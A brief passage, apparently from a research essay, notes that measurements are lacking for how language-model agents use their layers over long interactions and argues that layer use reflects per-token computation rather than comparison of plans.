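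Researchers lack both measurements for language-model agents. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) describes the link between long interactions and the number of layers a model effectively uses as underexplored. Even that number would measure only how much computation goes into each token, and a model can use all its layers without comparing any plans.
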